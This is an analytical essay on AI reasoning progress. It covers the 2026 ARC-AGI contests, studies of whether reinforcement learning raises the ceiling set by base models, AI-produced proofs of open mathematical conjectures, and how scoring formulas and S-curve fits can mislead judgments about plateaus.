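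A system with no neural network gives some support to Marcus's preference for hybrids. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a program that searches for the shortest set of rules that explains the examples. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks for a tiny fraction of a cent each. Combined with the 2025 winner's neural network, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. This was higher than either had scored separately, so the two methods must have solved partly different tasks.

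LeCun could also point to one result from 2025. The ARChitects, who came second, replaced their older system, which wrote grids one token at a time, with a model that fills in and revises the whole grid. The new system did substantially better. But the winning team had built on the ARChitects' old system and added a lot of generated practice data, so the one-token-at-a-time design wasn't the main obstacle.

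### The 2026 contest

In the results of 4 December 2026, Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, scored 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. The best entry a year earlier scored 24.03%. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) confirms that Chen's score is from the hidden part of the test. Three other teams passed 85%, the threshold for the grand prize. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, and the grand prize for that test remains unclaimed.

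One top-ranked entry, described by Frieder, used an open language model with 176 billion parameters, shrunk to fit on contest hardware by removing parts of the network and storing many of the remaining numbers in three bits each. For ARC-AGI-2, several agents worked separately, each writing and testing programs that turn the example inputs into their outputs. A refiner step then inspected their solutions and revised the answers. The entry scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard in twelve hours on four graphics cards. If the run covered the contest's full 240 hidden tasks, it took about three minutes per task.

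This system also uses a refinement loop, but with a far larger model than the 2025 winner's. Both the model's size and the loop mattered, and Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices. The system never trained on the test tasks. On ARC-AGI-3, it adapted only through the text in its context and the files its agents saved.

Tufa Labs gave a similar account of the version that won a prize in June. According to ARC Prize, its code-writing model had 27 billion parameters and could view the board as a picture, as a grid of characters or through a zoom tool. The team reported that hand-designed tools made the results worse, and that the gains came from better base models and from using pictures. The second and third prizes went to systems that chose moves directly without writing code. Because there were only three entries and they used different models, the ranking is weak evidence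 that writing code explains the win.

The contest also tested a forecast by Chollet and colleagues, who wrote in January 2026 that accuracy on the first two tests had become mainly an engineering problem, but that doing well efficiently still needed "fundamental science and new ideas". Less than a year later, four teams had done well within the contest's limits on hardware and time. Frieder, at least, used compression, faster software, more training and a better loop, which most people would call engineering.

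### Whether reasoning depends on knowing the domain

After o3, Chollet and colleagues narrowed their objection. They granted that reasoning models have some fluid intelligence but held that it works only in domains where the base model has enough knowledge and answers can be checked exactly. Mathematics, programming and ARC-style grids meet both conditions, and these are the areas where reasoning models had succeeded by the end of 2025. They wrote that human reasoning isn't bound to knowledge in this way.

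The comparison with people overstates how well people reason about unfamiliar things. They can do it, but like language models, they do much better with familiar ones. In Wason's selection task, a person sees four cards and chooses which to turn over to check a rule. Griggs and Cox found in 1982 that about three quarters of their students chose correctly when the rule was about the legal drinking age, but almost none did when a rule with the same logic was about letters and numbers.

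The objection had its best support in spring 2026, when ARC-AGI-3 appeared. Its designers avoided language, cultural symbols and any resemblance to existing games. They also compared the games with one another, and considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was less than half as long as separate solutions for them. Members of the public could play these games and models couldn't, as we would expect if the models' reasoning depended on knowledge they didn't have.

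Then Astra scored 99.95% on the hidden games. A supporter of the objection can reply that companies had used the intervening months to train on similar games, so the domain was no longer new. ARC Prize's results give this reply some support. In November 2026, Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was only two points better on the first test but scored 72.4% on the second. Being good at grid puzzles evidently doesn't make a model good at the games. Practice on games could explain the gap, but so could better memory over long tasks. The harnesses may also have differed, since the foundation's summary doesn't name the one used for each score.

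The reply can explain any result. If a model fails, the domain was new to it, and if it succeeds, its developer must have covered the domain. To be testable, the reply has to identify a domain as uncovered before the scores are known. This is possible when a new test is released, before anyone can practise on it. The first results on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 fit the reply, as the leading models started at about 3% and 0.5%. But the designers looked for tasks that are easy for people and hard for current models, which partly explains the low starting scores.

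The foundation hasn't withdrawn the objection, but its language has changed. In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues wrote that machines that adapt efficiently enough to make paradigm-shifting discoveries were "firmly within the realm of science fiction". In April, *ARC-AGI-3* called such machines "still well outside our reach". In September, the foundation called Astra a step change and meaningful progress towards generalization, and repeated that beating the test doesn't amount to AGI. It now emphasises that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. This claim about open-ended work is quite different from the earlier claim that models can't reason about what they haven't studied.

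### What ARC-AGI-4 will test

Faisal reports that the foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. It will be about what the organisers call the invention gap, meaning tasks that require new ideas rather than known ones. In September, the foundation had said it was considering open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement (AI systems that improve themselves) as subjects.

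The plan for ARC-AGI-4 may change what the series measures. When it launched ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize (2025) described AGI as the point at which no tasks remain that are easy for people and hard for AI. But inventing something new is hard for most people. If ordinary testers can't do the ARC-AGI-4 tasks, a low AI score would no longer show a gap between AI and people in general. If they can, the test will still measure that gap, and its first-day scores will be the clearest evidence so far on whether models need to know a domain before they can reason in it.

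It will also have to define invention in advance. According to Faisal, the foundation sees the AI mathematics of 2026, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude, as a sign that AI can work through open problems exhaustively once someone has stated them formally. By this standard, even solving a problem that had been open since 1859 counts as working through a known question. It is reasonable to distinguish between answering a question and thinking of one worth asking. But if the definition of invention changes whenever a model meets it, no score could show that the gap has closed.

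## Judging whether reasoning training adds ability or only brings it out

Base models did badly on the first ARC-AGI test, and reasoning models have nearly solved all three ARC-AGI tests. The training that turns a base model into a reasoning model clearly matters, but researchers disagree about what it does. Some hold that it only helps a model find answers its base model could already have produced, given enough attempts. If so, each base model limits the reasoning model built on it, and scores will stop rising once training has brought out everything the base model could do. Experiments on small models give this view some support, but it is harder to reconcile with the open problems that AI systems solved in 2026.

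### How reinforcement learning on checkable answers works

Reasoning models train on problems whose answers a program can check, so nobody has to show them worked solutions. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and the program gives a reward of 1 to every solution that ends in the right answer and 0 to the others. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the rewarded solutions and less likely to produce the others.

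A common version, called GRPO, compares each solution with the model's other solutions to the same problem:

weight = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose the model writes eight solutions and two are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right solution gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so all the weights are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. When a model solves a problem 1% of the time, all eight solutions are wrong in 92% of batches.

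A ceiling seems plausible because the training can reward only what the model writes, and at the start the model writes what its base model would have written.

### The study that found a ceiling

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, measured the limits of models' reasoning with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. With hundreds of attempts, pass@k shows roughly which problems a model can solve at all. If training adds new abilities, the trained model should stay ahead of the same model before training, however many attempts each gets.

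The researchers compared open models before and after reinforcement learning. For math, they tested three sizes of Qwen2.5, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and a Llama model with 8 billion. They used six math benchmarks, ranging from school arithmetic to the AIME, a US invitational exam. They also tested models on programming and on math problems that include images. On the harder benchmarks, each model got up to 1,024 attempts per problem.

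The trained models were far better on the first attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead after 128 attempts. The next table shows what happened as the team trained a 7-billion-parameter model for longer. Omni-MATH consists of olympiad-level problems, and MATH500 is easier.

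| Training | Omni-MATH, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

By step 450, the model's accuracy on Omni-MATH had nearly tripled, but when both models had 256 attempts at each problem, it solved about 43 fewer of the 821 test problems than the base model.

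The paper describes the base models as consistently ahead at large k (many attempts per problem), but its own numbers don't fully support this. After the initial training, all six models, each trained with a different algorithm, slightly beat the base model on MATH500 at 256 attempts. On Omni-MATH, three of the six matched or slightly beat it. The loss of coverage is clear only in the longer training run.

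Yue and colleagues found that one method, distillation, did raise the limit on what a model could solve. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger one. A Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek R1 solved many more problems than its base model at every number of attempts tested.

Even if the ceiling is real, these models were far below it. For all six algorithms, the trained model's first-attempt accuracy was more than 40 points below what the base model reached in 256 attempts. A plateau at that level would be a failure of the training method, and a better method could end it without a better base model.

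### A worked example of the crossing curves

If a base model solves every problem with probability 1% per attempt, its pass@k is 1 − 0.99ᵏ. If the trained model solves 90% of the problems with probability 80% per attempt and never solves the rest, its pass@k is 0.9 × (1 − 0.2ᵏ).

| Attempts | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 72% |
| 10 | 10% | 90% |
| 100 | 63% | 90% |
| 256 | 92% | 90% |

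The curves cross at about 230 attempts. In this example, training made the model 72 times as accurate but left it unable to solve a tenth of the problems. Most users would still prefer the trained model, because someone with 256 answers from the base model has to work out which one is right.

The trained model may have learned something new even if its curve crosses below the base model's. If training leaves it unable to solve 15 problems that the base model could solve, but able to solve five that the base model couldn't, its curve will still end up lower. Checking for such gains requires comparing which problems each model solved. Yue and colleagues did this for the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME. The base model solved 23 at least once, and the trained model solved 19, all of which were among the 23. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model solved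 all but one of those 20.

### Lucky guesses, short training runs and problems the base model never solves

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that picks one at random has a pass@1 of 0.1%, but its pass@1,024 is 64%. With that many attempts, a base model could get credit for a good share of the exam without reasoning.

The researchers checked for this problem by hand. They removed 12 of the 30 AIME questions because the base model could occasionally answer them without any working, then read the solutions to the hardest of the remaining ones. Leaving out one ambiguous case, the base model had at least one sound solution for five of the six questions it had answered, and the trained model for four of six. That sample is small, but the curves also crossed in programming, which is stronger evidence because a program that passes all its tests is almost never a lucky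 guess. Guessing probably inflated the base models' mathematics scores without causing the whole effect.

Another objection is that the training runs were too short and too narrow. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems from mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. They also took measures to keep its answers varied. The trained model solved some of the logic puzzles that the starting model failed however many attempts it got. On some mathematics benchmarks, where the starting model was already strong, coverage stayed flat or shrank, much as Yue and colleagues had found.

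Training length alone can't explain the difference, because the longer run in the table above lost coverage. The variety of problems probably mattered more. NVIDIA also started from a model already distilled from DeepSeek R1, so the experiment doesn't show what the same training would do to a plain base model.

A model that never solves a problem gets no reward to learn from. One way around this is to begin with easier versions and work upwards, the approach that *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) defends in reply to Yue and colleagues. Training the network on easy puzzles also changes how it handles hard ones, so it can improve on problems for which it has never had a reward.

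Showing that a model can never solve a problem is also difficult. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. Defenders of the ceiling can always say that the right answer would have turned up with enough attempts, and they'll be correct. Yue and colleagues note that even a program that chose tokens at random would eventually write the right solution. So the claim of a ceiling is meaningful only for a realistic number of attempts, and at that point greater reliability starts to look a lot like new ability.

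Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, and the base model gets each one right half the time. It will solve the problem about once in a million attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 97%, it will solve the problem 54% of the time. Training hasn't taught it any step it couldn't already do, but users can now expect a solution within a few attempts, when before they would almost never have seen one.

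### Whether training teaches new combinations

The 20-step example assumes that a model with all the parts can put them together. Several groups have tested this with artificial tasks, where they control exactly which skills the model learns before reinforcement learning starts.

*Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Lifan Yuan and colleagues, who first taught a model individual functions, f and g, but not the combination f(g(x)). If g drops the first letter of a word and f reverses it, f(g("stone")) is "enot". The model could then learn the combination through reinforcement learning, and its skill at combining functions carried over to new settings. The paper also summarises a less encouraging result by Qin and colleagues, who separated mathematical problem solving into planning, carrying out the plan and checking. Reinforcement learning mostly made models more reliable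 at carrying out plans for problems they already knew how to solve. On newer kinds of problem, weak planning limited them.

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) compares training three small models only on single operations, such as inserting a number at a given position in a list, with training them on tasks that combine operations. Training on single operations often made a model better at them but didn't reliably help with the combined tasks.

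*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) supports both findings. Its models first learned to imitate worked examples that chained three skills, and were then trained with reinforcement learning. Training on chains led to much larger gains on unseen combinations than training on single skills. The researchers then removed eight of the 24 skills from the reinforcement learning stage, and models did worse on chains that contained the missing skills. Practising those skills inside chains helped with longer chains, but practising them one at a time didn't help much.

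These experiments suggest a less strict limit than the one in the 2025 study. A model can solve problems its base model can't, provided it has the necessary skills and has practised combining skills. That leaves a lot of room for improvement, since 24 skills can form 331,776 different chains of four. But the models had at most 8 billion parameters wherever the papers give a size, and the tasks were toy problems. The skills needed for a research proof may be harder to list.

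### VP ≠ VNP

A model can't have memorised the proof of an open problem, and a lucky guess is unlikely to pass if a program checks every step. Programs can check proofs written in the language Lean, and Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that AI systems became good at translating ordinary proofs into Lean in the summer of 2026. A full proof can now count as a checkable answer, without the lucky guesses that make AIME results hard to interpret. The companies haven't published enough about their training for outsiders to know how much it rewards such proofs.

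The problem known as VP versus VNP concerns two formulas for a square table of numbers. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Larger tables have more terms, but the formulas still differ only in that some of the determinant's terms have a minus sign. Those minus signs make the determinant much faster to compute with known methods. For a 100-by-100 table, the determinant takes under a million operations, while the best known method for the permanent takes roughly 2¹⁰⁰, a number with 31 digits.

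In 1979, Leslie Valiant conjectured that the number of operations needed to compute the permanent of an n × n matrix, using only addition and multiplication, grows faster than any fixed power of n. According to *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, for over forty years nobody could show that it takes more than about n² log n operations.

Anthropic's proof shows that the number of operations is at least

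n^(c × (log n)^(1/3))

for some constant c. The exponent keeps growing with n, though very slowly, so the bound eventually passes n³, n¹⁰⁰ and every other fixed power. OpenAI published its own proof later the same day. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, compares the two bounds, and OpenAI's is slightly weaker, with a fourth root of log n where Anthropic's has a cube root. Both are far below the 2ⁿ operations of the best known method, so the true cost of the permanent is still unknown.

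People seem to have contributed little to the mathematics. According to Anthropic, an internal Claude model discovered the proof, wrote the 70-page paper and produced about 73,000 lines of Lean, while staff helped with the presentation (Faisal, 2026, *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*). The company's account doesn't establish who chose the problem or how many attempts failed first.

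There is some evidence that the method was new. 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, reports that Tom Gur, a Cambridge researcher, thinks the advance goes far beyond mathematicians' earlier techniques. 张 also notes that the two proofs share some ideas and differ at key steps. The two companies' models may have reached the same ideas because the published literature already suggested them. If so, part of each proof combines known material that people had failed to put together in 47 years. We can't tell how large that part is from one expert's reaction within days of publication.

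### The local smoothing conjecture

When a ring-shaped ripple closes in on its centre, the water there can shoot up very high, but only for an instant. In 1991, Christopher Sogge conjectured that waves in general are much less sharply focused at a typical moment than they can be at their worst moment. Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang proved the two-dimensional case in 2019.

In October 2026, an OpenAI model proved the conjecture in every dimension. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture, about how small a region can be if it contains a needle pointing in every direction. Wang and Joshua Zahl had proved the three-dimensional case of Kakeya the year before. According to *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese site DoNews, OpenAI had the proof on 18 October and a Lean version the next day.

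In that report, outside experts become involved only after the proof exists, when OpenAI asks them how to release it. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes their job as organising groups of people to understand the new results. The company calls its manuscripts "a form of raw research data", which is a fair description of a proof that nobody can explain yet.

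杨 identifies the key to the proof as a new auxiliary equation, which describes something easier to control than the original wave. Mathematicians who study waves have long used such equations, but this one apparently didn't exist before. The proof therefore does more than rearrange published lemmas, though it isn't a wholly new kind of mathematics.

Another proof from that month, of the unique games conjecture, follows a similar pattern. The conjecture is a claim about which optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for most of her career, read the AI version the night it came out. In messages quoted in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), she wrote that it introduces "a completely new bizarre code", unlike either of the two standard ones. Researchers in her field had long used codes in such arguments, so the model kept part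 of an established approach but came up with a new code for it.

She also found the paper almost unreadable and its citations often irrelevant, which makes it hard to judge what is new. Huiberts (2026) argues in *This is normal bad work* that anyone who proves a theorem should tell readers which steps are new and which are well known, and that OpenAI's manuscripts don't properly credit the ideas they use. Most claims about the originality of these proofs, whether for or against, are provisional until specialists have worked through them.

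Chollet's claim that models can only recombine what they have absorbed rules out nothing in mathematics until someone specifies how large the recombined parts are. Lean reduces every proof, including the best human work, to elementary steps, so if the parts are single steps of logic, the claim is true of people as well. The new equation and the new code are evidence against the claim if the parts are whole techniques from the literature.

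### What the successes say about a ceiling

Nobody has reported giving a base model a few hundred attempts at proving VP ≠ VNP, so the proofs don't directly test the claim of Yue and colleagues. Perhaps the base models of 2026 are much better than those of 2025, and reinforcement learning still only brings out what is there. But if a base model's limit is high enough to allow a proof of a problem that was open for 47 years, that limit can't explain why a model stalls on matrix puzzles.

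The ceiling can also rise if a developer trains the next base model on a trained model's best solutions. This is a form of distillation, the one method that raised the ceiling in the 2025 study. In the 20-step example, the first model solved the problem once in a million attempts, and its successor solves it about half the time. Reinforcement learning on the successor can then reach problems whose correct solutions were previously too rare to reward.

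The record of successes gives much less information about how often models fail. In October, OpenAI released manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) notes that these were under 10% of the problems the model had tried. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), puts the number tried at about 4,000, mostly with a single prompt each, so the success rate was about 9%.

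A single success refutes the claim that models can't solve open problems, however many failures the company left out. But estimating how capable the models are requires the failures too, and the 9% success rate is hard to interpret because it depends on which 4,000 problems someone chose. The roughly 3,600 failures would be the best place to look for a limit. If they were scattered across subjects and improved models went on to solve them, that would suggest the earlier models lacked reliability or time. If they all needed the same kind of idea and later models kept missing it, that would be evidence of a ceiling.

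Complexity theorist Lance Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that settling P versus NP, the question of whether every problem with quickly checkable answers can also be solved quickly, needs new techniques that AI won't find on its own. He wrote this before the proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the question. Even after that proof, his December post in Computational Complexity, *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), advised readers not to expect AI to settle P versus NP soon. His prediction is good in that it could turn out to be wrong. He also admits that in 2022 he thought AI was a long way from checking the details of his proofs, and that he didn't imagine it would be finding proofs within five years.

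A reported failure can be out of date within months, as happened with the Riemann hypothesis. In August 2026, the Chinese news site that carried 张's report ran a headline that Anthropic had attempted the hypothesis and failed. By late November, Levent Alpöge had proved it with Claude.

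## Judging whether a flat stretch in the trend will last

The failure on the Riemann hypothesis stood for only about three months, but test scores can stay flat for much longer. The curve is less helpful than it looks for judging whether the next models will do better, because a scoring formula can make steady progress look flat, and the early part of a rising curve gives little information about where it will level off. Knowing how earlier flat stretches ended is more useful.

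### How a scoring formula can hide steady progress

RHAE squares a system's efficiency, so a system that goes from using ten times the human number of moves on an ARC-AGI-3 level to using twice the human number raises its score for that level from 1% to 25%. If it then halves its moves to match the human number, its score rises from 25% to 100%.

Suppose a developer halves the number of moves every three months.

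| Month | Moves, as a multiple of the human number | Score from the formula | Score in an official run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0.06% | 0% |
| 3 | 20 | 0.25% | 0% |
| 6 | 10 | 1% | 0% |
| 9 | 5 | 4% | 4% |
| 12 | 2.5 | 16% | 16% |
| 15 | 1.25 | 64% | 64% |

The last column starts with zeros because the ARC Prize Foundation stops a system at five times the human number of moves. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the effect of this cutoff on scores as negligible. That is fair for ranking models, since the lost levels would be worth less than 4% each, but here the cutoff keeps a fourfold improvement from showing in the scores.

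Giving later levels more weight also makes progress look sudden. If a system learns to finish one more level of a five-level game every few months, always as efficiently as people do, its score will rise from 7% to 20%, 40%, 67% and then 100%. The larger gains are partly justified because later levels are harder.

The scoring formula probably exaggerated both the flat start of ARC-AGI-3 scores in early 2026 and the surge that followed. A tester can check this by plotting the number of moves on a logarithmic scale and letting a few runs continue past the cut-off.

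Other measures can make progress look too fast. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, rates models by their time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length here means the time a skilled person needs. If t is that time and p is the model's chance of success, METR's basic formula is

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where α rises with the model's ability and β sets how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β).

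*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyses METR's results for 228 software tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty. It finds that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes, so the models that followed it could lengthen theirs easily until they reached about 30 minutes. Beyond that point, the same rate of improvement in ability lengthens the horizon more slowly, which looks like a slowdown.

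### Why early scores don't reveal the maximum

Scores on a test often follow an S-curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. The usual formula is the logistic curve:

score = M / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

M is the maximum, k is the speed of the rise and m is the midpoint. Suppose the best score on a new test is 2% at launch and 10% four months later. The table shows three curves that pass through both scores but have different maxima.

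| Month | Maximum 60% | Maximum 80% | Maximum 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 4.6% | 4.6% | 4.5% |
| 4 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 6 | 19.5% | 20.2% | 20.6% |
| 8 | 32.2% | 35.5% | 37.7% |
| 12 | 52.2% | 65.3% | 76.7% |
| 16 | 58.5% | 76.9% | 94.7% |

At month 6 the curves are still within about a point of one another. On a test with 100 questions, a score near 35% has a standard error of almost 5 points, so a tester couldn't reliably tell the curves apart at month 6 or even at month 8. They differ clearly by month 12, but by then the lowest curve has almost levelled off and there is little left to forecast.

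The same thing happened with FrontierMath Tier 4, the set of research-level mathematics problems. The best score was about 5% at its launch in July 2025, and GPT-5.2 Pro, released that December, scored 29.2%. Those two scores fit an S-curve with a maximum of 60% and one with a maximum of 100% equally well, but the lower curve gives 59% for September 2026 and the higher one gives 94%. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% that month, on a revised version of the set.

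*Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) reports an extremely wide confidence region for the maximum of a logistic curve when the data come only from its early and middle parts. Passing the midpoint, where growth starts to slow, doesn't settle the maximum either, because a logistic curve is at exactly half its maximum there but other S-curves may not be. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) explains that early data are much more useful when the maximum is already known, as in an epidemic, which can't infect more people than the population contains. For an AI test, we know the highest possible score, but the highest score the models can reach is in dispute.

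According to *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, fitting programs also tend to flatten an S-curve as early and as low as the data allow, and noisier data make this worse. An S-curve fitted to AI scores will therefore probably show a plateau too early.

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models and found that its midpoint, after which growth slows, had already passed on 6 June 2025. Their curve was much closer to the horizons than METR's exponential curve. But Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two aren't directly comparable, because METR fitted its curve to the logarithm of the horizon, which gives short horizons as much weight as long ones.

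We can check that curve against later results. METR put the horizon at about an hour in March 2025. Even if it had doubled by June, a curve with its midpoint at two hours would level off at four. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, nearly seven times that maximum. They used new and harder tasks, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But the gap is much larger than the factor of 2.3 by which ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, estimates that a systematic error in the human times could change horizons.

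Ge and colleagues also offered a better idea, which doesn't depend on that curve. They treat a model's ability as its base ability multiplied by its reasoning ability, each with its own S-curve. When one levels off, the other can keep rising, so the product can look exponential for years. In their account, growth ends when nobody finds the next method. They put the midpoint of the reasoning curve at June 2026 and wrote that nobody can tell from data alone whether growth will plateau or continue. METR finds that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, so there is no sign of the slowdown yet.

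### The wall in pretraining

The best-known claim of a plateau concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers measure progress in pretraining by the loss, also called log-perplexity. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and checks the probability it assigns to "chocolate". The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over all the tokens in a text. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69, and at 80% the loss is 0.22.

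In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then working with OpenAI, found that the loss falls in a regular way as developers use more computation, provided they also enlarge the model and its training data:

loss = (C₀ / C)^0.05

C is the amount of computation and C₀ is a constant. Researchers call such formulas scaling laws. With this exponent, ten times the computation lowers the loss by about 11%, and the next tenfold increase lowers the already reduced loss by another 11%. A graph of loss against computation therefore flattens even when the law holds perfectly. Evidence that pretraining has reached a limit would have to show that the loss no longer follows the law.

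In November 2024, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Outsiders couldn't check his claim until two years later, when *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's own loss measurements for 13 base models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI tested each model on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of training.

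Sutskever was largely right about OpenAI's models. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points to a chart in which the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model. Raschka reads the same chart as proof that pretraining isn't plateauing, but that reading fits 2026 much better than the years before it.

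Then the loss began to fall quickly. In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the record. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The slower rate raises the typical probability of the right token by about 2% a year, and the faster one by about 17%. According to the fitted lines, the loss fell more in nine months of 2026 than it had since 2022.

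METR's estimates of the change range from four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. The earlier flat stretch may also be partly a measurement artefact. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens. If a new scheme splits a file into 90 tokens instead of 100, each token carries more information, and a model that predicts the file equally well will have an 11% higher loss per token. Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that OpenAI hadn't corrected for this, and reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is a measurement artefact.

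Raschka regrets that the published chart shows release dates rather than the amount of computation. Without figures for computation, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether its models departed from the scaling law or the company didn't train them at a larger scale.

The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, favours the explanation that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem around March 2026 and released the accumulated research all at once. If gw is right, the flat stretch wasn't caused by a limit of the method, but the sevenfold rate won't last, because the backlog will run out.

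Anthropic's record supports this view. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss kept falling while OpenAI's was fairly flat, and that the fall sped up less clearly in 2026. The two companies used different texts, so their losses can't be compared directly, but the shapes of the curves can. Capability scores show a similar difference in timing. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), notes that OpenAI's rate of progress on Epoch AI's index roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Someone following only Anthropic's models would have missed the first speed-up.

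### What these trends imply for abstract reasoning

Pretraining loss is a poor guide to scores on reasoning puzzles. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A preview of o3 was also far ahead of GPT-4o on the first ARC-AGI test. The plateau on the Mensa Norway puzzles ended while OpenAI's loss was flat. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that the loss describes the base model, so it doesn't measure anything that reinforcement learning adds later.

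The mismatch also occurs in the other direction. When OpenAI's loss began to fall faster in 2026, neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's own index of capabilities showed a matching change in trend. Techkoll reports a possible explanation from three METR researchers, which is that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A model can improve at that while its loss barely changes, and the balance between these two kinds of improvement has shifted over time. Loss is therefore not a reliable way to predict whether matrix scores will rise, though a better base model probably helps later training.

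Reasoning training speeds up progress on some measures more than others. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated around the arrival of reasoning models on three of its four measures. Scores on the fourth, WeirdML V2, kept rising at a steady rate. In that test, a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. Epoch suggests that recent training hasn't focused on such restricted conditions.

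Time horizons have the opposite weakness, since they include the effects of all training but cover mostly software. In January, METR (2026) put the doubling time over its whole record at about 196 days, and the November figure of 3.6 months is a little over half that. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changes by less than 10% when the human times are treated differently, so the trend is more reliable than any single horizon. He couldn't rule out that METR biased the results by giving its harder tasks to more skilled people.

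But a rising time horizon on software tasks doesn't guarantee progress on puzzles. The longest horizon METR measured in spring 2025 was an hour or more, yet o3 solved only 3% of ARC-AGI-2 tasks, which took people a few minutes on average. The time a person needs for a task predicts its difficulty for AI fairly well among METR's tasks, but not when comparing software tasks with ARC-AGI-2's coloured-grid puzzles.

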